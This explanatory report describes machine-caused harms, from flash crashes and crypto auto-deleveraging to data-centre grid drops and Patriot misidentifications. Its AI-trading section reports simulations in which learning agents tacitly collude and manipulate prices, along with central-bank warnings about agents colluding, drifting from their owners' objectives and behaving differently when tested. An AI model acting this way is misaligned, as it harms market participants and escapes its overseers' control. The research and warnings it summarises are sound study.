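At 14:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds, under a rule that applies when the next trades would move the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

There was also a second shortage of buyers, in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved unusually fast, and when they did, the firms' offers disappeared from the order books. Some sell orders were then filled at placeholder bids as low as one cent, which nobody had expected to be used. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their values moments earlier. The exchanges cancelled those trades, but an investor whose stop-loss order had sold a share at half its earlier price got nothing back, because the fall was less than 60 per cent.

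Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the US Senate that the Dow Jones index of large companies had fallen about 3.9 per cent by 14:42. It then lost another 573 points, about 5.5 per cent, in five minutes. Most prices had recovered by 15:00.

### The dispute over its cause

Many readers thought the regulators were blaming the fund company. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), for example, summarises their report as attributing the crash to a sell order in the futures market. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the order was a small part of the day's trading and that the company sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. This is a strong objection to the idea that the order was enough to cause the crash by itself. The program sold by the same rule while the price fell and while it rose, so the effect of its sales must have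 depended on how many others were willing to buy.

The best-known study of the high-frequency traders is *The Flash Crash*, by the economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues. They grouped the 15,422 accounts that traded the E-mini that day by behaviour and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. Those 16 traded more than 1.4 million contracts but rarely held a net position of more than 3,000, far too few to absorb the fund company's sale. They traded much as they had on the previous three days. Kirilenko's group concluded that the high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash, but that their response to the selling had made prices more volatile.

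Simulations suggest a larger role for fast trading. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) models a market with slow and fast traders, and defines a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 per cent followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. The simulated market averaged more than one such crash per run, but had none with only slow traders. Fast trading can therefore produce flash crashes under the model's assumptions, though this does not establish what would have happened in 2010 without the 16 accounts.

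Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette tried to measure the feedback directly in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012). They estimated the E-mini's branching ratio, the average number of further price changes that each price change triggers, which plays the same part as *k*. Their estimate rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to about 0.7 from 2007 onwards, which would mean that most price changes in 2010 were responses to earlier ones. But this method can overestimate the ratio, because trades also cluster for reasons unrelated to feedback. A later study of crypto trading used a similar method in a calm market, estimated a ratio of about 0.56, and attributed that level to clustering.

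In 2015 the United States charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them so that supply or demand looks larger than it is. He pleaded guilty the following year. The CFTC said that his large sell orders on 6 May 2010 had contributed to the imbalance behind the crash, but he had switched off the program that placed them shortly before the steepest part of the fall. He may have weakened the market without setting off the plunge. Sarao chose to deceive, so in this case only the programs that treated his orders as real were acting without human judgment.

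The strongest evidence for feedback is that the futures stopped falling after a five-second pause in trading. The pause only gave buyers time to return. The large seller's program went on selling for several minutes afterwards, and there was no good news about Greece. This is one episode, so the timing could be a coincidence, but it fits feedback better than it fits an explanation based on the amount of selling alone.

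### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

Late on Friday, 10 October 2025, President Donald Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Bloomberg's *Crypto’s Record Selloff Sparks Intrigue Over Who Got Wiped Out* (2025) put the value of the lost positions at a record 19 billion dollars. It named the tariffs as a major reason, along with leverage, automatic sales and a lack of buyers at an odd hour. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) adds that crypto trades around the clock without the automatic halts that other markets use.

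SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's commentary, counts at least 1.6 million liquidated accounts and describes about 19.3 billion dollars as "value destroyed". This overstates the traders' losses, because the figure is the full size of their positions, including the part their deposits did not cover. At tenfold leverage, deposits of about 1.9 billion dollars would have supported all those positions, though actual leverage varied from trader to trader.

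Most of this trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Every trader who bets on a rise has a counterpart who bets on a fall, and the exchange pays the winner from the loser's collateral. When prices fall faster than the exchange can close the losing positions, the losers' collateral no longer covers what they owe. Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover the shortfall, but on 10 October the losses exhausted them.

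Several exchanges then turned to auto-deleveraging, in which a computer closes winning traders' positions so that the exchange owes them less. The usual rule ranks these traders by profit multiplied by leverage and closes the highest-ranked positions first. According to Chitra, the exchange BitMEX introduced this ranking in 2016, and exchanges that handle well over 95 per cent of perpetual futures trading now use it.

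When traders on traditional derivatives markets cannot pay what they owe, people manage the default, and courts can settle disputes. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that crypto systems in which users hold their own assets often cannot recover debts later, so they need a rule that a computer can carry out at once. Hyperliquid, one of the largest such exchanges, publishes its rules and a record of every trade.

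Chitra found that Hyperliquid closed positions worth about $2.1 billion by auto-deleveraging in 12 minutes, in 34,983 separate steps that affected 19,337 accounts. No person could have assessed each closure in that time. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) examines three waves within five of those minutes, worth about $177 million, $93 million and $387 million.

When an exchange closes a winning position, the trader usually keeps the profit made so far but can lose protection against further price moves. Suppose an investor owns Bitcoin worth 100,000 dollars and has an equal bet against it, so that gains on one cancel losses on the other. The price falls by 10 per cent, and the exchange closes the bet because it is in profit. If the price then falls by another 10 per cent, the investor loses 9,000 dollars on coins that the bet had fully protected. SKrypto warns of this danger to hedged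 portfolios.

Hyperliquid also seems to have taken more from the winners than it needed. Chitra estimates that its losing accounts fell about 100 million dollars short, and that auto-deleveraging cost winners 45.0 to 51.7 million dollars more than necessary to cover the gap. The estimate depends on how a winner's loss is counted, and Chitra lowered an earlier figure after critics pointed out that auto-deleveraging reduces winners' profits but not their deposits. He suspects that Binance, the largest crypto exchange, overused auto-deleveraging far more, but Binance has not published the account records needed to check this.

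### How much the forced sales fed on themselves

Accounts of the crash usually describe a chain reaction in which each liquidation lowers the price and sets off more. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) tested this with Hyperliquid's records. It uses the formula above, with *k* as the value of further forced sales that each dollar of forced sales triggers.

*k* was surprisingly low. It was about 0.03 on the day before the crash, reached about 0.2 in the first half hour, when most of the selling took place, and then declined. A second method gives a similar result. Hyperliquid sold $644 million of positions on its order book in that half hour, and $733 million in total over almost 16 hours. If the first figure is the initial shock, feedback enlarged it by a factor of only 1.14, compared with the factor of 10 that a *k* of 0.9 would have produced.

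A fund attached to Hyperliquid partly explains this. It automatically takes over failing positions without selling them on the order book, and it absorbed 63 per cent of the forced selling. In the worst minute, the exchange force-sold 641 million dollars of positions, and the fund took 576 million. The sales it absorbed could not push the price down, so the fund kept *k* low when the selling was heaviest. Garcia Seuma predicts a higher *k* on exchanges without such a fund, but nobody can check this yet.

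The price still fell steeply, because each sale moved it much further than usual. For the six main coins on Hyperliquid, the price impact of a trade during the crash averaged between 3 and 9 times its normal level. In this account, the damage came mainly from a large shock, many leveraged positions close to their limits and a shortage of buyers, and less from a long chain of sales.

However, the study covers only one exchange. Trading across exchanges keeps their prices close together, so a forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower the price on Binance and trigger liquidations there, which then lower the price on Hyperliquid. The study's *k* does not include this loop. Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), an earlier paper in the same series. The value of *k* for the whole market is unknown and could have been much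 higher than 0.2.

Garcia Seuma compared seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025 and found that pre-crash estimates of the formula's *k* did not predict how severe each crash would be. This makes sense if *k* depends mostly on buyers who leave after the fall begins.

Binance also valued some of its customers' collateral at prices from its own order books, where a few coins had fallen far below their prices on other exchanges. Its computers therefore liquidated traders whose collateral, at those other prices, was still worth enough to support their positions. Binance later reimbursed customers $283 million.

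### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In the crashes of 2010 and 2025, most programs did what their owners intended, and their combined effect caused the damage. Knight Capital's loss came from one program that malfunctioned. The firm handled about 10 per cent of all trading in American shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was preparing its order router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, for a new service on the New York Stock Exchange.

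The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once tallied the shares traded so that Power Peg would stop sending orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop at that point.

In July 2012 a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The new code reused a marker on incoming orders that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker started the old Power Peg code, which had no working counter and kept sending orders to the exchanges.

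In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders that Knight had received into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these trades.

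That is an average of about 10 million dollars for every minute the fault lasted, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. The positions grew by an average of almost 150 million dollars a minute, so the time Knight took to stop the router largely determined how much it had to unwind. If the positions grew steadily, stopping after ten minutes would have cut them, and probably the loss, by more than three-quarters.

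Knight lost time at all three stages of intervention. At about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems began sending staff automatic e-mails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these 97 e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. When the market opened, senior employees noticed a large position building up, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because it was accumulating in an account that collected trades from several sources.

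Stopping the router took longest because Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. The technicians supervising the router could intervene, but they left it trading while they looked for the fault. At one point they misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then ran Power Peg as well, which made the problem worse.

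An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, which the router would have passed in about one second at its average rate, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The staff watching the positions had to remember the limits because their screen did not show them, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy.

The SEC blamed Knight and its procedures, and said a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the event. It also criticised Knight for fixing earlier faults too narrowly. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight then changed that desk's system but did not review the others. Knight paid a 12 million dollar penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule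 requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

Most of the loss fell on Knight and its owners. But in 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Some investors got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, so the total harm to the public is hard to calculate.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

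Ten years later, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell European shares worth 58 million dollars, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of an index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about 7,684 dollars. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the entry created an order to sell 444 billion dollars of shares in 349 companies.

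A fault in the display helped to hide the error. The screen was supposed to multiply the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was not working, so the software used −1 as the price. The trader saw −58,000,000, which looked right. A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all those that could be overridden. The trader then clicked "OK" in a last window that gave the total as about 196 billion dollars.

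Automatic blocks that the trader could not override had already removed 248 billion dollars of the order. The next stage removed another 7 billion, and the remaining 189 billion went to an algorithm designed to spread sales over the rest of the day. The algorithm started at 08:56 and worked as Citigroup expected. By the time the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, the algorithm had sold shares worth 1.4 billion dollars. A broad index of European shares fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost 48 million dollars.

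The FCA says only that the fall in the index "coincided" with Citigroup's sales. The sales were small compared with the total value of the companies in the index, so other traders probably added to the fall by selling too or withdrawing their offers to buy. If so, an individual error set off the same kind of feedback as in 2010.

One could argue that this case does not belong in the record of machine harm, because the bank and the trader caused the loss and the algorithm only carried out an instruction. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the British regulator responsible for the safety of banks, calls the trader's mistake "the immediate cause". The regulator also faults Citigroup for having no absolute limit on the total value of such an order in London, although its New York desk had one.

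The mistaken order, to sell 189 billion dollars of European shares on a British public holiday, went to an algorithm that had no step for checking it with the trader. A human broker would almost certainly have called back to ask. The trader was formally in the loop but approved the order without understanding its size, so nobody had assessed either the total or the individual sales.

The case also gives reason to doubt that more human supervision would have solved the problem. Fixed rules stopped 255 billion dollars of the order before trading began and suspended orders worth another 163 billion while the algorithm was running. The people assigned to watch did much less. One team failed to pass on 284 automatic alerts, and was asking other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. Another emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

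At 09:07, about ten minutes after the sales began, the trader noticed that the desk's exposure was wrong. Cancelling the sales took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. The algorithm was spreading them over a whole day, so by then it had sold less than 1 per cent of the 189 billion dollars. The program that sold futures in May 2010 finished its entire order in about 20 minutes.

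## Many machines reacting at once because they share settings or models

Machines that have different owners and don't communicate can act at the same moment because the same event triggers them all. Each action may protect the machine's owner and be too small to affect anyone else, but thousands at once can unbalance a power grid or a market. On 22 July 2026, after a fault on a single power line in northern Virginia, data centres stopped drawing about 3,800 megawatts from the grid. That was almost twice what Spain lost in the three groups of trips before its blackout, though no blackout followed in Virginia. The equipment that switched the data centres to backup power followed fixed rules. Central banks now worry that AI trading agents, which learn their behaviour, could have a similar effect on markets if many of them respond alike.

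### One trigger, many acts

When many machines react to the same event at once, blocking one prevents only that machine's share of the harm, because the others are responding to the event itself, whereas blocking an early act in a cascade can prevent everything that would have followed from it.

Suppose 60 data centres each draw 25 megawatts, and each has a 1 per cent chance of disconnecting when the voltage dips. A dip then removes 15 megawatts of demand on average. If the chances are independent, five or more sites will disconnect in only about one dip in 3,000. If all 60 have the same settings and experience the same dip, they will disconnect together, so there is a 1 per cent chance of losing all 1,500 megawatts at once, though the average is still 15. Testing a single site would not reveal the difference, because its chance of disconnecting is 1 per cent in both cases.

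Most groups of machines fall between these extremes. For *N* machines of equal size, the effective number of independent ones is

*N*(eff) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two machines' responses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.5, sixty sites carry about as much risk of a large joint loss as two independent sites that are thirty times bigger. Adding more sites barely helps, because *N*(eff) can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

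Grid operators have mostly prepared for single failures. The N-1 rule requires them to keep the grid running after the loss of any one line or plant, but sixty customers whose equipment has the same setting can all disconnect at the same time.

### How data centres count voltage dips

NERC's *Incident Review* explains how this happened on 10 July 2024. At about 19:00, a device that protects equipment from lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnected the line, and its controls then reconnected it automatically. Utilities commonly allow this because many faults on overhead lines are brief, as when a branch brushes a wire and falls.

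This fault persisted, so every attempt to reconnect the line caused another short circuit. Nearby customers experienced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage to 25 to 40 per cent of normal. The relays cleared all six faults correctly.

During these dips, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 separate data-centre loads at 25 to 30 substations. The largest was 85 megawatts, and losing that load alone would barely affect a grid of that size.

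Data centres have backup systems to keep their servers running through a voltage dip. In one common design, batteries take over instantly and the site returns to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. In another, a spinning flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to reconnect the site by hand.

Most of the lasting loss came from an additional control that counts voltage dips. After a set number of dips within a set time, typically three in one minute, it moves the data centre to backup power until someone reconnects it. The third dip on 10 July came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

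The line's controls and the data centres' counters each worked as their owners intended, but nobody had checked how they would work together. A longer pause between reconnection attempts could have kept typical counters below three, but it would also have kept the line out of service longer whenever the first attempt failed and a later one succeeded.

### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

Two years later, a larger event followed almost the same sequence. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states, and from Dominion, the local utility. At 07:56 a conductor pulled out of its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. Relays correctly cleared the fault each time, within about a twentieth of a second.

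| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reconnect the line, in seconds after the first fault | 0.5, 16, 21, 76, 82 | Immediately, then 16, 21, 76, 81 |
| Demand that left the grid | About 1,500 megawatts | About 3,800 megawatts |
| Highest frequency (normal is 60 hertz) | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Return to the grid | Hours for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

According to Dominion's log, the first loss, of 2,970 megawatts, came 24 seconds after the line first opened. That was just after the third and fourth voltage dips, which would fit the kind of controls that counted dips in 2024. PJM has so far said only that the cause was probably how the data centres respond to voltage disturbances.

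The voltage rose, as it had in Spain, because much less current was flowing through the lines. PJM says this high voltage caused a second group of data centres, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to switch to backup power about a minute after the first.

The event was therefore both a simultaneous reaction and a cascade. The first wave of data centres reacted together to the dips, and when they left the grid, they created the condition that triggered the second wave. The last attempt to reconnect the line came ten seconds before the second wave, so another dip may also have contributed.

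The two waves total 4,069 megawatts, but Dominion estimates the net loss at 3,869, and total demand on PJM's grid fell by 3,779. Some sites may have returned to the grid between the waves.

The sudden surplus of generation raised the frequency. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes. Dominion attributes the voltage recovery to its operators and to relays that automatically disconnected capacitors. In Spain, by contrast, operators had to connect every reactor by hand.

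Neither event caused a blackout, so both are near misses rather than cases of harm. The safety margins were also fairly comfortable. PJM reported that the 2026 event had no significant effect on reliability, and NERC wrote that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level in the 2024 event.

Data centres in Virginia cut their demand by about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024, a similar amount in February 2025 and about 3,800 megawatts in July 2026, a trend that worries engineers. The July 2026 drop was less than 4 per cent of demand on PJM's whole grid, but 22 per cent of demand in Dominion's area, where the voltage problem arose. NERC (2026) has also reviewed cases in which cryptocurrency mines cut their demand when the voltage dipped.

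### Sensitive equipment or poor coordination

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, disagrees in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, arguing that the 2024 event came from two uncoordinated protection schemes and that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to batteries costs an owner almost nothing, while a power cut to the servers can cost a great deal, so each owner sensibly chose cautious settings. The industry then copied its designs from site to site, so the sites all reacted alike.

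Savalia's account explains the 2024 event better, because the counters kept most of the demand off the grid, and their effect depended on the timing of the reconnections. Bernabeu still has a point, because a site that returned to the grid by itself after each dip would have caused much less trouble, whatever the other sites did. Savalia himself wants owners to retire counting schemes that keep a site off the grid for hours.

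The risk of many data centres switching to backup power at once can go unnoticed. If a data centre switches without interrupting its servers, its records show a success, so the owner has no failure to investigate. Testing that building alone would not reveal what happens when others nearby switch too. The grid operator PJM had a similar problem earlier with wind and solar plants, whose inverters disconnected during minor disturbances. Regulators are now drafting rules that would make data centres stay connected through short voltage dips.

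### From shared settings to shared models

Shared rules have caused investors to sell at the same time before, and *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives two examples. In October 1987, investors held 60 to 90 billion dollars of shares under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell. Like the data centres' counters, each formula was meant to protect one owner. In August 2007, funds that chose shares by mathematical rules held similar positions and sold them together.

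AI agents from different companies may interpret the same news in the same way, because many companies build their agents on the same few language models. Kohli cites earlier research in which two leading models' judgments of whether news was good or bad had a correlation of 0.78. It also found that language models' forecasts of share returns extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did.

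The Bank of England has repeatedly warned about this risk. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers. She added that the danger would grow if the agents' objectives drifted from those their owners had set. But she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly.

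Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had given a similar warning in May 2024 about "deep trading agents", which Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* describes as semi-autonomous systems that human traders may not fully understand. In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026, his view was that such agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the whole committee had examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information.

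The Bank is running simulated markets with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out what makes agents behave alike. It is also considering safeguards such as kill switches.

### Programs that learn to move together

Economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have studied whether trading programs can learn to coordinate without communicating. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes their experiments. The programs use Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation. After every trade it updates one entry:

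new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × latest result

Here *w* is the weight of the new experience, and the result includes the value of the situation the trade leads to. If *w* is 0.1 and the table gives an expected profit of 100 dollars, a loss of 200 lowers the entry to 70. The program sometimes tries actions at random, but less often as it learns.

In the first experiment, several such programs traded on information about an asset's changing value. Other simulated traders bought and sold for unrelated reasons, which added noise to the price. If the programs competed fully, each would trade heavily on its information and move the price against the others. They would each earn more by trading less, as a cartel would. The programs' profits rose above the competitive level when the noise was low or high, but not when it was moderate.

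When there was little noise, the programs learned to hold back from heavy trading. If one traded too heavily, it pushed the price past a threshold and the others then traded aggressively, which made the deviation unprofitable. When there was a lot of noise, the programs learned no such strategy. Aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, so the programs lowered the value of those trades in their tables and seldom tried them again. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". It resembles the data-centre case more closely than the low-noise strategy does, because the programs act alike through a common flaw in how they learn.

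Collusion of this kind makes markets less liquid. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second experiment with a more dangerous result. The programs in it could also plan ahead, and some investors in the market bought because the price was rising. Without communicating, the programs learned to buy together after good news, push the price above the asset's value, and then sell to the investors who had followed them. They could also do the reverse with a falling price. They settled on this strategy when enough of the other trading followed the price.

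Goldstein considers such experiments more credible than laboratory studies of people, because AI agents don't know whether they are in a simulation or a real market. This is a reasonable assumption for programs that only update a table, but a less safe one for language models. Breeden's speech refers to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests. The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one, with a few informed traders who meet repeatedly under stable conditions. The experiments show that AI agents can learn to coordinate, but give little idea of how likely this is.

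How closely machines act together also depends on the type of AI. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Q-learning investors coordinated well, but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Investors based on language models held more varied beliefs and coordinated less, so agents that share a model don't always make the same decision.

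### A simulation of AI wealth advisers

In a simulation published in October 2026, Kohli tested which kinds of sharing lead AI agents to sell at the same time. The agents managed many clients' savings and invested in 20 large American companies. Stock prices combined patterns from 8,312 real trading days between 1990 and 2022 with the effect of the agents' own trades.

Each agent's assessment of the shares depends partly on its model and partly on the client's circumstances. The agent adjusts the portfolio when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large price moves. Automatic risk limits also run every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30 per cent halve their holdings when the portfolio has fallen more than 15 per cent from its peak.

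The main measure is the size of the five-day fall, caused by the agents themselves, that is exceeded in only 1 per cent of five-day periods. This was 0.62 per cent when the agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent.

Kohli based the models' market shares on real chatbot use, where one provider had 80.5 per cent in September 2026. At that concentration, the average correlation between two agents' views was about 0.49. By the formula for *N*(eff), the agents' views varied like those of about two independent investors, however many clients they served. Even if no provider had a significant share, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5, because the views of different companies' models are also correlated.

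Such agreement did not make market-wide selling worse. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed the main measure by 0.2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. An agent that comes to prefer one company usually sells shares in another to buy shares in the first. Thousands of agents with the same opinion can therefore all buy the same few companies' shares, but the effects on the market as a whole largely cancel out.

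The shared risk limits had a much larger effect. When volatility rose, the limits required many agents to reduce their shareholdings at the same time, regardless of their assessments of particular companies. Giving the agents more varied limits cut the main measure by 52 per cent. Kohli also compared the AI agents with an older kind of automated adviser that made the same assessments but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large.

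This matches what happened in Virginia. The data centres had many owners and several designs of backup system, but this variety did little good because so many had a control that responded to the same dips. In both cases, the danger came from sharing a trigger for acting in the same direction at the same time.

Sharing a model did matter when the model was wrong. In another test, Kohli fed agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by 1.05 per cent when the information reached only the dominant provider, which served about 80 per cent of agents, and by 0.19 per cent when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the number of providers made little difference.

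Most of the agents' effect came from selling at the same time, and the price fall triggered little further selling. Kohli estimates the feedback factor *k* in the formula for market crashes, and it reached only 0.06 even under harsher assumptions. Garcia Seuma's estimate for the crypto crash of 2025 was also low, at about 0.2. A market can fall a long way without much of a chain reaction if enough machines sell in the first round.

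The agents did the most damage in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed real price histories with agents managing 10 per cent of the market, the agents deepened the fall of early 2020 from about 40 per cent to about 48 per cent. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before it ended, so the market's lowest point was no lower.

These figures depend heavily on the simulation's design. The simulated agents follow rules written by Kohli and are not language models, although the correlations between their views come from studies of real ones. The simulation represents other investors only through the way prices respond to trades, so none of them can spot a bargain and buy, or sell ahead of the agents. The finding about risk limits is more believable than any particular percentage, because investors following simple rules of this kind sold together in 1987.

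### Whether it has happened in a real market

No regulator appears to have attributed a real market fall to AI agents trading on their own. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes harm that such agents could plausibly cause but records none that has occurred. Fear of AI, which InvestmentNews' *Why are investors (and many others) so scared of AI right now?* discusses, can also lower share prices even if no AI agent sells anything.

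The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that AI agents have never contributed to a market fall. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they could easily miss a contribution. A large contribution still seems unlikely so far, given Breeden's account of how trading firms use autonomous AI.

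## Air defences that fire on a mistaken classification

Armies and navies automated air defence early because an incoming missile can leave a crew only seconds to respond. The Phalanx gun on warships and the land-based Patriot missile system can both fire on a computer's classification alone. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries whose computers had reported incoming missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The computers followed fixed rules, like the relays and trading programs in the earlier cases.

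### From a radar echo to a category

A radar measures the direction and distance of whatever reflects its signal. Software joins successive echoes into a track, calculates the object's speed, course and altitude, and compares these with stored criteria to classify the object. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so it flies straight at the battery. But an aircraft descending towards an airfield behind the battery can fly much the same path for a while.

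Identification friend or foe (IFF) is meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The battery or ship transmits a coded question, and the aircraft's transponder replies automatically. IFF has several modes, some encrypted and some also used by civilian air traffic control. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the battery may lack the right codes.

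*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two firing modes. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight. If an operator is confused or distracted and does nothing, the system will therefore fire in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

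Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks the mode suited Safeguard, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because crews could not control each step of an engagement quickly enough to stop ballistic missiles.

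### Why most alarms can be false

How far a crew should trust an alarm depends on what share of the objects in the sky are hostile, which statisticians call the base rate. In an invented example, a radar follows 1,000 tracks, of which 5 are hostile. The system flags 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the friendly ones.

| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged | Total |
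|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Friendly tracks | 9.95 | 985.05 | 995 |

About 5 alarms are true and 10 are false, so two alarms in three are false, even though the system classifies 99 per cent of all tracks correctly. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile tracks that the system flags, and *f* the share of friendly tracks that it flags by mistake. Raising *s* to 100 per cent barely changes the result. Lowering *f* from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes 83 per cent of the alarms true.

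In a mass attack, almost all of the same system's alarms are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, it produces 495 true alarms and 5 false ones. A crew that trains for such an attack learns to trust the alarms, even though it should doubt them when few tracks are hostile.

The invasion of 2003 was much closer to the quiet night. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries engaged 9 ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With 60 Patriot units deployed, the batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Those two made up 18 per cent of all engagements, although they amounted to only about one for every 20,000 sorties.

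Firing can be reasonable even when most alarms are false. If one alarm in three is true, a commander who counts only lives would fire whenever a missile that got through would kill more than twice as many people as a mistaken shot. Checking first is better if there is time. The formula gives only an average, and some aircraft are far more likely than others to be misclassified, such as one descending towards a battery with a dead transponder.

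### The British Tornado

The Tornado shot down on the night of 22 March 2003 was such an aircraft. It had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the deaths of its pilot and navigator.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but its crews could defend themselves against such missiles. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queried the track and received no reply. The crew followed its rules of engagement and fired.

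The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too broad. They covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them as soon as the aircraft started to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have.

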